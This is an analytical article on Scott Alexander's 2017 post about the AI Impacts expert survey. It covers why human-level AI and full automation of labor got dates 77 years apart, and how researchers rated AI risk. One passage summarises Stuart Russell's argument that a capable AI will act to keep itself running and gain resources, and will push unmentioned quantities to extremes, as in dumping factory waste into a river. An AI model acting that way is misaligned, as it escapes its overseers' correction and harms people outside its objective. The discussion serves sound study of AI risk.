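# Scott Alexander's 2017 post "SSC Journal Club: AI Timelines" and the expert survey it examined

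## The survey, the post and the rival readings

"SSC Journal Club: AI Timelines" is a post about a survey in which machine learning researchers estimated when artificial intelligence would outperform people. Scott Alexander, a writer and psychiatrist, published it in June 2017 on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He argued that the researchers' answers contradicted one another, and that many researchers accepted the standard arguments about danger from advanced AI without treating the danger as urgent.

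Katja Grace, who ran an AI forecasting project called AI Impacts, conducted the survey with John Salvatier, Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. Alexander disclosed at the end of his post that Grace, the lead author, was his girlfriend. He also pointed readers to her write-up of the results, so his reading and hers are not independent judgments of the same data. But his criticism of the dates rests on published numbers that anyone can check.

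### The sample and the questions

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues tried to survey everyone who had published at NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, in 2015. They contacted 1,634 authors, and 352 (21%) replied in May and June 2016. People with strong views on a subject are more likely to answer a survey about it. To limit this bias, the team left the topic out of the invitation, promised confidentiality, kept the questionnaire to about 12 minutes and offered payment.

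They then compared respondents with a random sample of non-respondents and described the differences as small. Their table shows that respondents were somewhat more junior (8.6 years in the field on average, against 11.1) and had fewer citations. These differences matter less because neither seniority nor citation count predicted when a respondent expected human-level AI. The region where respondents had studied as undergraduates did predict it. The forecast was 30 years for those who had studied in Asia and 74 years for those who had studied in North America.

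Each respondent received a random subset of the questionnaire because twelve minutes was too short for all of it. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), which gives fuller results than the paper, covers the arrival of human-level AI, the speed of progress afterwards, the likely effects on humanity, the value of safety research and 32 milestones, which are narrow tasks such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. Each person who reached the milestone questions saw only four milestones, so some of these forecasts rest on as few as 24 people. The total of 352 respondents therefore overstates how many people contributed to any single forecast.

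The survey put two versions of its question about human-level AI to different respondents. Most answered about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A smaller group answered about full automation of labor (FAOL), which is reached when "for any occupation, machines could be built to carry out the task" and to do it "better and more cheaply than human workers". Both groups were instructed to ignore cases where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption", so neither question was about whether employers would replace their staff. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and FAOL should become possible no later than HLMI.

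AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* (ESPAI is short for Expert Survey on Progress in AI) shows that the two groups reached their questions differently. People in the HLMI group read the definition and gave their forecast at once. People in the other group first made forecasts for four jobs: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated and made a forecast for it, before reaching the question about all occupations.

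AI Impacts also split each group in half. One half answered fixed-probabilities questions: in how many years will the chance be 10%, 50% and 90%? The other half answered fixed-years questions: how likely is it within 10, 20 and 50 years? (For HLMI a typing error turned the 50 into 40.)

### From single answers to an aggregate forecast

Either way, each respondent supplied three points, each pairing a number of years with a probability. For example, a researcher might give HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 15 years, a 50% chance within 40 and a 90% chance within 100. On a graph with years along the bottom and probability up the side, these are three dots on a rising line.

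Grace and colleagues turned the dots into a full curve. They used the gamma distribution, whose cumulative curve starts at zero today and climbs toward 100%, with a shape set by two adjustable numbers. For each respondent, they chose the two numbers that minimized the sum of the squared vertical distances between the curve and the three dots. Such a curve generally cannot pass through all three dots, so the fit loses some information. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 repeat of the survey and found individual fits that matched two of a respondent's dots but fell far from the third. But replacing the gamma curves with ones that pass through every dot barely changed the combined result.

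The way the team combined the curves matters more. For each future year they read off the height of every respondent's curve and took the ordinary mean. If F₁(t) is the probability that the first respondent's curve gives to HLMI within t years, F₂(t) the second respondent's, and so on for n respondents, the aggregate forecast is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The headline date is the year in which this mean curve crosses 50%.

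A mean of probabilities can be far from what most respondents think. If one of five researchers gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by a certain year and the other four give it 0%, the mean is (50 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 10%. But only one of them gave 10% or more, and the median, or middle answer, is 0%.

Something similar happened in the 2016 survey. The aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within nine years. But when AI Impacts took simple medians, the middle respondent to the fixed-years question gave only a 1% chance within ten years, and the middle respondent to the fixed-probabilities question put the 10% point 15 years away. The aggregate therefore doesn't show that half of all researchers saw at least a 10% chance within a decade. For distant dates the distortion reverses, because a minority who expect HLMI very late or never pull the mean down. Adamczewski found throughout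 the 2023 data that the median curve began below the mean curve and later overtook it. He still considered the mean reasonable, and was quite unsure which method was best.

By this method, HLMI was 50% likely within 45 years and full automation of labor was 50% likely within 122 years, a gap of 77 years. Full automation was 10% likely within 20 years. Alexander counted from 2017 and dated the two 50% forecasts to 2062 and 2139. His June 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, which returned to the survey, gives 2061 and 2138, which match a count from 2016, when the researchers answered. The 2017 post also has a small error, giving a 20% chance of full automation by 2037 where the paper gives 10%.

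### The argument of the post

Alexander wrote the post in five parts. He opened with the two dates and the disagreement among individual researchers, some of whom thought strong AI practically certain by 2035 while others gave it a chance of 20% or less by 2100. He then went through the milestones and teased the researchers for rating their own job as the hardest to automate, though he wondered whether they simply knew its difficulties better than they knew a novelist's. The third part, on risk, interested him most. Most respondents agreed that the problem described in a well-known argument for danger was real, but few ranked it among the most important in the field, and Alexander multiplied three of the survey's percentages to estimate how many respondents ought to be alarmed. Next he compared the results with an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, and was puzzled that the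 expected dates had not moved closer after several years of fast progress. He ended with the respondents' support for more safety research, and compared them to people who agree that the poor need money more than they themselves need luxuries but keep buying luxuries.

### How people read the results

Grace and her co-authors presented the dates as forecasts. In the abstract they put the 45 years for all tasks next to a rounded 120 years for all jobs, without remarking on the conflict, and said that the results would help policymakers anticipate advances in AI. *Viewpoint*, the journal version of the paper, kept the same wording. The researchers also asked why anyone should trust such forecasts. A long study of political experts had found that they predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation, and AI might be harder to predict than politics because it depends on scientific breakthroughs.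 But the researchers noted that fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy had progressed steadily over the long run, and that AI performance had shown similar trends, which experts could use in their predictions. They added that the average of many people's predictions is known to be better than the prediction of a person picked at random.

Altmetric, which tracks attention to research, ranked *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* 16th among the most discussed articles of 2017. According to AI Impacts' *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI*, most of the coverage summarised the findings. Tech Republic, for example, listed the 45-year and 122-year estimates as separate takeaways. But Yahoo warned that predictions about distant technology are often imprecise, and The Register mentioned how widely the estimates varied. MIT Technology Review was suspicious of forecasts of about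 40 years because that is roughly how long a forecaster has left to work, though AI Impacts found no evidence for this theory. Adamczewski found evidence that the HLMI results from these surveys circulated far more widely than the results for full automation of labor.

Alexander thought the gap between the dates made it hard to say that the experts held a strong opinion. He wrote that "everything they say contradicts each other and quite often themselves". He still thought the survey showed that researchers were very unsure, which was enough to refute a claim he had often heard, that no serious AI researcher saw any chance of human-level AI before 2050. He took this as a reason to be less certain. He thought that sizeable minorities or small majorities accepted the arguments about AI risk and wanted further investigation, while very few saw an emergency. He allowed that one could take comfort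 from this, or worry that the experts had accepted the premises of an alarming argument without being alarmed.

Grace was franker about the conflict between the dates on her own blog than in an academic journal. Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, reported large framing effects, which are changes in people's answers caused by how a question is asked. Researchers gave much later dates when they were asked about particular jobs first, or when they were asked for probabilities instead of years. They also seemed unaware of how much they disagreed, since more than half guessed that their own view of when HLMI would arrive differed "not much" from the typical researcher's. But she found "broad support" for both the premises and the conclusions of AI safety arguments. Until then it had been hard to tell whether the researchers who spoke publicly about AI risk were a loud minority or had wider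 support among their colleagues, and she took the survey as confirmation that the concern had become mainstream. She stressed the extent of the agreement, while Alexander, looking at the same percentages, stressed how few of the researchers drew the consequence.

The harshest reading came from an investor who blogs as Bayesian Investor and signs himself Peter. Peter (2017), in *Do AI Experts Exist?*, took the abstract literally and arrived at a period of 75 years in which machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people and yet could not automate every occupation. He tried several charitable explanations, found none convincing, and came to suspect that researchers were telling funders and voters what each wanted to hear. In that case, he wrote, most of them were either liars or had so little understanding of when HLMI would arrive that they did not notice a huge shift in their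 own estimates. Publishing at a machine learning conference, on this view, does not make anyone an expert on the arrival of human-level AI. For all that, his own beliefs moved only modestly. He had been 90% confident that human-level AI was between 10 and 300 years away, and he widened the range to between 8 and 400. (He was counting in the subjective years of very fast brain emulations, so the range in calendar years would be much shorter.)

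These readings disagree about whether the two dates amount to a rough forecast, an admission of uncertainty or no knowledge at all. They also disagree about how seriously researchers took a risk whose premises many of them accepted, and about whether the researchers' forecasts were any good. Nobody could check the forecasts in 2017, but the respondents had given 20 of the 32 milestones at least an even chance of being reached within ten years, and those ten years ended in mid-2026.

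## Why human-level AI was given two dates 77 years apart

On Slate Star Codex, Alexander called the HLMI question and the question about full automation of labor "basically the same". If rewording could move the date from 2062 to 2139, he argued, it was hard to claim that AI experts had a strong opinion. Grace and colleagues had called the questions "logically similar", but the logic is stricter than that. Because occupations consist of tasks, full automation should be possible no later than HLMI. For every number of years t,

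P(FAOL within t years) ≥ P(HLMI within t years)

Someone who gives HLMI an even chance within 45 years should give full automation at least an even chance in the same period. No individual researcher in the survey broke this rule, because each answered only one of the two questions. The contradiction is between two groups, which should have held similar beliefs because AI Impacts assigned researchers to them at random. Alexander's remark that the experts quite often contradict themselves is therefore stronger than this gap supports.

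Chance probably doesn't explain the gap between the two dates. Only 97 people answered the question on full automation, compared with 259 for HLMI, but the gap also appears within regions. Researchers who had studied in Asia put HLMI 30 years away and full automation 104 years away. Those who had studied in North America put them at 74 and 169 years.

### The medians for all four versions

The gap also survives without the averaged curves behind the headline dates. Grace published the plain median answers to each version of the question:

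| Question | HLMI | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% |
| Chance within 40 years | 30% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 3% |
| Years until a 10% chance | 15 | 50 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 90 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 100 | 200 |

At twenty years the two groups differ by a factor of a thousand. That ratio is fragile because a median so close to zero can change tenfold if a few people type 0.1 instead of 0.01. The answers in years are a better guide, and their median for full automation was a little more than twice as far away as their median for HLMI.

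The table contains a separate inconsistency between fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions. Researchers asked how many years it would take for HLMI to be 50% likely gave a median of 40. Those asked for its probability within 40 years gave a median of 30%, although the first group's answer implies 50%. Grace found the same pattern for most of the tasks and occupations, and also among people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, so the habit is common to forecasters in general, not just AI researchers. Nobody knows which format gives better forecasts, and the team averaged the two.

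Occupations come out later than tasks in both formats, so this habit cannot explain the gap, though it may have widened it. Half of the occupations group made no forecast beyond 50 years, and the median forecast in that half was only a 3% chance by then. The year in which such a person's curve reaches 50% depends mostly on the shape of the gamma distribution. The curve also has to approach 100% eventually, even for someone who thinks full automation may never come. For these reasons, 2138 is safer to read as "well after this century" than as a specific date.

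### Alexander's details

Alexander's post gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2037. The correct figure is 10%, and he seems to have confused it with the 20 years in the same sentence of the paper. The error makes the two groups' estimates look closer together than they were. He also writes in one place that full automation is 125 years away, but the paper's figure is 122. Neither error affects his argument.

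His claim that "a few dozen" of the researchers saw a 100% chance of human-level AI before 2050 has weaker support. He seems to have taken it from a graph in the paper that shows the fitted curves of a random subset of respondents. Half of the HLMI group could not express certainty, because the highest probability in their question was 90%. Curve fitting can turn such an answer into near-certainty. Adamczewski found a respondent in the 2023 data who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, while the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Even in 2023, when forecasts were much earlier, about 85% of those who estimated the chance of HLMI within 20 years put it at 75% or less.

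Alexander didn't need the few dozen. The medians alone refute the claim that no serious researcher saw any chance of human-level AI before 2050.

### The gap in later surveys

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, keeping almost all the questions identical (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the three sets of dates. The last three columns below are calculated from those dates by subtraction and division.

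| Survey | HLMI 50% likely | Full automation 50% likely | Wait for HLMI | Wait for full automation | Ratio of waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 45 years | 122 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 38 years | 142 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 24 years | 93 years | 3.9 |

(The journal version of the 2023 paper has 2136 for full automation in the 2016 survey, which matches the rounded 120 years in the original abstract.)

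The gap between the two dates shrank from 104 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023, but both forecast waits also became shorter, and the inconsistency grew slightly in proportion to them. It persisted after the release of ChatGPT and a year of public argument about AI.

Between 2022 and 2023, the expected wait for HLMI fell by 37% and the wait for full automation by 35%. Two groups answering differently worded questions revised their forecasts by nearly the same share, which suggests the answers contain some information. From 2016 to 2022, however, the wait for HLMI fell by about 16% while the wait for full automation rose by about 16%. The samples for full automation were small in those years (97 and 202 people, against 774 in 2023), so the later comparison deserves more weight.

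AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the results of the 2024 survey. Its subtitle ends with "sooner than we thought", so the dates presumably moved earlier again, but the short summary has no figures for tasks or occupations. Even if both dates moved earlier, they could be as far apart in proportion as before.

### Possible explanations

In the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote that they did not know what caused the gap. They and others have proposed several explanations, most of which can be tested with the survey's data.

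Alexander thought the researchers had no firm opinion to report. The newer surveys provide good evidence for this, since only 7.6% of respondents indicated that they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Someone who has never worked out a date has to come up with one while filling in the form, and will rely on whatever cues the form provides.

But this can only be part of the explanation. Hasty guesses should scatter in both directions, yet the occupations group gave later dates in all three surveys, so something in the questions must have pushed them that way. The answers to a fixed wording are also fairly repeatable. The HLMI date moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, even though the team had drawn a new sample. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, a computer scientist, who put an almost identical HLMI question to other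 experts. His medians were 2061 for AI researchers and 2065 for roboticists, close to the 2057 that Grace's respondents gave in the same format. This repeatability shows that the forecasts were not random, but it doesn't prove that people held the opinion beforehand, since many people can improvise in the same way from the same words.

The HLMI question asked people to assume that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption". The question about occupations did not, so a researcher who expected a devastating war could reasonably have given a later date for the occupations.

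A rough calculation shows how likely disruption would have to be to explain these answers. Let p be the probability of a disruption within 20 years. If HLMI is 10% likely without one, full automation should be at least (1 − p) × 10% likely overall. For that to equal the median answer of 0.01%, p would have to be 99.9%. The 2023 medians at twenty years were 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation, which still requires p to be about 93%. Hardly anyone can have thought disruption was that likely. In *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a former AI Impacts employee adds that most respondents probably didn't read the wording closely enough to notice the difference.

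Peter, the Bayesian Investor, suspected that researchers were telling people what they wanted to hear, promising funders a result within a career and assuring voters that their jobs were safe for a generation. This idea at least fits the direction of the gap, since the impressive capability got the earlier date and the unemployment got the later one.

The idea that researchers shaded their answers to calm voters fits badly with the occupations group's answers about particular jobs. They expected truck driving to be automatable in 10 to 13 years, depending on where they had studied, and retail sales in 10 to 20. Researchers trying to calm voters would probably have given later dates for these jobs. If researchers had wanted to promise results within their own careers, senior ones should have given earlier dates for HLMI, but seniority made no difference. The survey was also confidential, so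 respondents had little to gain by shading their answers.

Some respondents may have read "automatable" as "automated". If they took "full automation of labor" to mean that machines had actually replaced all workers, they would have added decades for laws, habits and investment. Peter rejected this explanation as wishful thinking, partly because the word "unaided" in the HLMI definition should have pushed that date later, if anything. He was working from the short definitions in the paper. The full 2016 questionnaire included the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption" for both groups, so anyone who answered about adoption was not following it.

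People do skip instructions, and Grace and colleagues thought from testing the questions that some respondents might have made this mistake. But for it to explain the gap, as the former AI Impacts employee points out, respondents would have to imagine employers paying people for more than 50 years to do work that machines do better and more cheaply. A long delay for adoption should also have pushed back the forecasts for truck drivers and retail staff, yet those dates were early. The misreading probably added something to the later date, but it is unlikely to account for most of it.

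The inequality at the start of this section holds only if an occupation consists of tasks. Grace meant "task" broadly enough to include a whole occupation as one complicated task, but respondents may have had something smaller in mind, such as translating a page or labelling an image. A job also involves deciding what needs doing, dealing with vague expectations and answering for the result. On that reading, HLMI could come well before full automation, and the researchers did not contradict each other.

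Answers from 2023 count against one possible explanation, that some respondents thought of tasks as mental and of occupations as partly physical, and so allowed extra decades for robotics. That year the occupations group also had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. The largest category of answers was computer and mathematical work (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners (56) and management (49). In most of these jobs, judgment matters more than dexterity. The answers fit the broader explanation that jobs are hard to automate because they are hard to specify.

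**Thinking through particular jobs first.** Before people in the occupations group reached the question about all jobs, they had estimated when one especially hard-to-automate job would be automated. Full automation can't come before the last occupation is automated, and they had just been led to think about which one that would be, so a consistent person could no longer choose an early date.

The same reasoning answers Alexander's question about what job could take 40 years longer to automate than AI research, which the respondents had dated last of the four jobs. There need not be a particular one. Someone who is unsure about hundreds of jobs should expect at least one to be harder to automate than it looks, and should therefore put the date for automating all of them later than the expected date for any single job.

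HLMI also requires machines to do the hardest task, but nothing led the HLMI group to look for that task, and there are signs that they didn't. In 2023 the forecast for "every task" was 24 years, while the forecast for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was 27. However, mostly different people answered the two questions, and such a problem may not count as a task that human workers can do. If the HLMI group was thinking of typical tasks and the other group of the hardest job, the later date is the more careful answer to the question as written.

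The former AI Impacts employee also suggests that easy sample tasks may have led respondents to give earlier dates for HLMI. That can't have caused the original gap, because in 2016 the HLMI group made its forecast straight after reading the definition.

Of these explanations, the job-by-job questions and the narrow reading of "task" fit the data best, and both could easily have contributed. The surveys provide no way to separate their effects, because everyone who saw the word "occupation" had also gone through the list of jobs.

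### Müller and Bostrom's earlier dates

An older survey is weak evidence for the list of jobs as the explanation. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups of experts, conducted in 2012 and 2013. It defined HLMI as a machine that could match an ordinary person in "most human professions", and the median answer was 2040. Asking about professions evidently does not lead to dates in the next century by itself. The evidence is weak because "most" is a much lower bar than "any".

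Alexander was puzzled that Grace's dates were later than Müller and Bostrom's. He noted that her team had set a higher standard, since machines had to do every task better than humans rather than most professions equally well. But he thought the sample was the likelier reason, because Müller and Bostrom had included people from conferences on the philosophy of AI and on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their most mainstream group, drawn from a list of the top 100 AI researchers, gave a date of 2050.

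Alexander was comparing 2040 with 2062, which come from different question formats. Grace's median was 2057 in the fixed-probabilities format, which the earlier surveys had used. The change from the full sample to the top-100 group accounts for ten of the 17 years between 2040 and 2057. The stricter definition and everything else account for the other seven, so he was probably right to put the sample first. Samples can matter far more than this. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a group of mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030.

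### Combining the two dates

Most people who cite these surveys leave out the later date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Of the seven that gave a forecast for human-level AI, six gave only the HLMI date and one also gave the date for full automation. AI Impacts itself gave a headline forecast of 37 years in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), and admitted that this figure "biasedly" omits the answers about full automation.

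Adamczewski treated the questions as two versions of one question and pooled the answers, giving each version equal weight. Using medians instead of means, he got a 20% chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He argued that readers will remember a single number whatever researchers do, so that number should include both groups. He also pointed out that the survey team already merges fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which disagree as well.

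Adamczewski was only moderately confident that pooling is an improvement, and the doubt is reasonable. If the two groups understood the questions differently, 2073 is a compromise between forecasts of two different events. Respondents were also split on full automation by 2080 and by 2100, with one large cluster thinking it nearly impossible and another nearly certain, so a date in the middle represents few of their views. Pooling does stop people from picking whichever date suits them, but quoting the range from 2048 to 2103, as he advised, is better than quoting 2073 alone.

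Another part of the 2023 survey supports the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. Extending that pace gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. But reaching human level in one research area is easier than automating every job.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a newer forecast, made in April and May 2026 by a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry. It defines AGI by both occupations and tasks. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave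 an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The 2050 date assumes that it happens this century, so it leaves out the 20% chance that it does not. For an overall probability of 50%, the conditional probability has to be 50 / 80, or 62.5%, which is halfway between the 2050 and 2065 points and gives a date of roughly 2057. The definition is easier to meet than HLMI in most respects, because it leaves out physical work, a tenth of the tasks and the requirement that machines be cheaper. Even so, a question that names every non-physical occupation produced a date within this century, without the panel having to go through a list of jobs first.

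### An experiment to separate the explanations

The former AI Impacts employee suggested asking the same people both questions. That would show whether they notice the conflict and which date they give up when they do, but not what caused it. To find the cause, researchers would need four randomly chosen groups, two asked about tasks and two about occupations. In each pair, one group would answer straight away, and the other would first estimate when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon and the others on the list could be automated. All four groups would get the same assumption about disruption and the same answer format. AI Impacts has so far compared only two of these combinations, tasks without the list of jobs and occupations with it.

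If the list of jobs causes the late dates, both groups that see it will give late dates, whichever word the question uses. If researchers think an occupation is more than its tasks, both groups asked about occupations will give late dates, including the one that never saw the list. A follow-up question could ask everyone when employers will actually have replaced their staff. Those who were already thinking of adoption would give a date close to their first. Asking the same people the original question again a month later would show how much of each answer they had made up on the spot. The 2023 survey asked almost 2,500 researchers one question or the other, enough for more than 600 in each of the four groups.

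## Whether researchers took AI risk seriously

The survey's main question about danger was based on an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook. Respondents read a summary of the argument, which Grace published. Russell is worried about machines that are very good at choosing whichever action scores highest on some measure of success, called a utility function, rather than about machines becoming conscious. That measure may not match human values, which are very hard to define. He also argues that a sufficiently capable system will act to keep itself running and gain resources, whatever its task, because both help it succeed.

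Russell adds a mathematical reason why a small mismatch can do great harm. A system whose objective depends on only some of the quantities it controls will often push the others to extreme values. For example, a factory controller might set output, cost and the amount of waste going into a river, but have instructions only to raise output and cut cost. If dumping waste saves even a little money, the controller scores best by dumping as much as possible. Russell compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

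Respondents then rated how important the problem was, how valuable it was to work on now and how hard it was. In 2016, 70% called it at least moderately important, but only 5% placed it among the most important problems in the field and 8% thought it more valuable to work on than other problems. The later figures come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and its 2023 repeat. The last row is from a separate question about AI safety research in general.

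| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderately important problem | 70% | 82% | 86% |
| Among the most important problems in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |
| More valuable to work on now than other problems | 8% | 27% | 31% |
| Less valuable to work on now than other problems | 63% | 40% | 30% |
| Harder than other problems | 33% | 57% | 57% |
| Society should give safety research more priority | 47% | 69% | 70% |

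(The 47% is Alexander's sum of two rounded percentages. Grace and colleagues later gave 49%.)

### Alexander's 14%

On Slate Star Codex, Alexander tried to work out how many researchers ought to have been alarmed. He wrote that 50% of them saw at least a 10% chance of human-level AI within ten years, that 40% thought an intelligence explosion would more likely than not follow, and that 70% accepted Russell's argument. (An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI that can do AI research improves itself very fast.) He multiplied the three shares:

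0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.14

Alexander estimated that about 14% of experts would believe that AI might arrive soon and be superintelligent and hostile, nearly three times the 5% who ranked the problem among the most important. He said that he got this figure by naive multiplication and had no individual answers to check it against.

The first factor is wrong because Alexander read an average as a fact about half of the researchers. The median answers show that fewer than half saw a 10% chance within a decade. The exact share can't be calculated from the medians, but if it was 18%, the product would fall to 5% and the discrepancy would disappear.

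Multiplying also assumes that the three opinions are independent. Even with Alexander's figures, the share of researchers who held all three could be anywhere from 0% to 40%. It would be 40% if everyone who expected an explosion also held the other two views, and 0% if none of them were among the 50% who thought AI might be near, which is possible because the two groups add up to only 90%.

The 70% figure is also a generous count, because it includes the 31% who called the problem only "moderately important". Respondents could agree that an argument points at a problem without expecting hostile machines. Someone could give HLMI a 10% chance within ten years, an intelligence explosion a 60% chance after that, and badly misaligned goals a 10% chance. They would meet all three of Alexander's conditions but put the chance of the whole sequence at 0.6%.

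His point holds without the multiplication. The questions about Russell's argument came as a set, so the same people judged how important the problem was and how valuable it was to work on. In 2016, 70% called it at least moderately important and 63% called it less valuable to work on than other problems. Those shares total 133%, so at least 33% of respondents must have given both answers, whether or not the opinions were independent. The same calculation for 2023 gives a minimum of only 16%.

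### Too early, or easy to ignore

Alexander charitably suggested that researchers thought the problem was real but saw little point in working on it yet. The median respondent in 2016 gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 40 years, so waiting was reasonable for anyone who expected to know far more about such machines in 20 years. Only a third thought the problem was harder than others in the field, so most had no special reason to want work to start early.

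Timing doesn't fully explain why researchers' opinions changed, because the largest change didn't come when the expected date moved the most. Between 2016 and 2022 the forecast date for HLMI moved by only one year, yet the share who considered the problem less valuable to work on fell from 63% to 40%. Over the next year the date came 13 years closer, but that share fell by only ten more points, and the share who placed the problem among the field's most important fell from 21% to 13%. The systems researchers were working with may also have changed their minds.

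The harsher explanation was that people accept an argument but don't act on it, because acting would take a lot of work and make them look weird. The best evidence for this is that the median researcher gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Anyone who means that number literally has trouble explaining why most other problems deserve more work. Grace found it especially notable that scientists would say this about their own project, though she allowed that they might be misusing small probabilities.

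However, Alexander's comparison with people who keep buying luxuries works only if the researchers already held these beliefs. According to Grace and colleagues, a third of the 2016 respondents had thought only a little or very little about when HLMI would arrive. Many of them may have first read Russell's argument in the questionnaire, found it plausible and rated it before they had a chance to act on it or ignore it.

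Alexander also hoped that the next survey would show a majority in favor of more safety research, and it did. Baobao Zhang, one of Grace's co-authors, surveyed machine learning researchers again with other colleagues in 2019. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), they report that 68% wanted AI safety, broadly defined, to have higher priority. They had reworded many of the 2016 questions, but AI Impacts got almost the same result with the original wording in 2022. Both surveys came before ChatGPT and the share barely rose after it, so most of the change came before the 2023 public argument about AI risk.

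This majority does not show that most researchers accepted Russell's argument. AI Impacts counted work on making models easier to interpret, formal verification and policy research as safety research, and a person can want more of all three without fearing a machine that seizes resources. AI Impacts also asked about priority relative to the present, so if safety research grew between 2022 and 2023, a steady 70% means that researchers wanted a higher level of it in 2023 than in 2022.

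### The intelligence explosion answers

Alexander was puzzled that about 40% of respondents to the 2016 survey thought the intelligence explosion argument was more likely right than wrong, yet the median estimate of the chance of such an explosion was 10%. He got the 40% by adding half of the 21% who gave the argument about even odds of being right to the 29% who called it likely or quite likely.

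The first figure is a share of people and the second is a probability, so the number to compare with 10% is the median respondent's confidence in the argument. That also happens to be about 40%, since half of the respondents chose a band below 41% and half chose a band above it.

The wording explains much of the remaining difference. In AI Impacts' 2022 version of the argument, technological progress "could" become more than ten times faster in under five years if AI systems do nearly all research and development. The 10% was for a much stronger claim, that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI. For a dramatic speed-up of technology, such as a tenfold one, the median was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. A straight line between those points gives about 26% at five years. The word "could" may account for the rest, because the argument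 can be correct even if the speed-up never happens.

Alexander's first guess, that researchers found the argument sound but didn't expect an intelligence explosion, was close. He also wondered whether they knew what "intelligence explosion" means, but the question didn't use that phrase. His method gives 44% for 2022 and 41% for 2023, so growing belief in an explosion does not explain the growing support for safety research.

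### The chance of an extremely bad outcome

Respondents also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity. Alexander reported 40% for a neutral effect, but the paper's May 2017 version lists medians of 20% for extremely good, 25% for good, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad and 5% for extremely bad. Separate medians need not sum to 100%, and these sum to 80%. Alexander may have calculated the 40% by subtracting the other four figures from 100%.

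Alexander found the results much the same as those of Müller and Bostrom's top-100 group. That group's figures sum to 100, as means do, so he was probably comparing the new survey's medians with the older survey's means. The difference is large for this question. In 2022, the median probability given to an extremely bad effect was 5%, while the mean was 14%.

The median probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three surveys, but individual answers varied widely. In 2022, a quarter of respondents put it at zero and 48% put it at 10% or more. In 2023, 38% put it at 10% or more. That year, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of that group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

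From 2022, AI Impacts also asked directly about extinction. The median probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5%, but it was 10% when the question specified human inability to control AI as the cause. The narrower event cannot be more likely, so this is another inconsistency between groups who saw different wordings. Other surveys produced lower estimates. In 2019, Zhang's respondents gave a median probability of 2% for an extremely bad effect. In a 2022 forecasting study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, put it at 0.38%.

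How a survey defines catastrophe matters at least as much. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030, but a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe.

### Who answers these surveys

After the 2023 survey, several researchers objected that its results exaggerated the concern in their field. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the questions and declined to take part. He disliked being told to assume that HLMI will exist, and doubted that respondents were doing careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions did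 not specify a mechanism for extinction. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face suspected that such surveys attract junior people and people eager to be heard.

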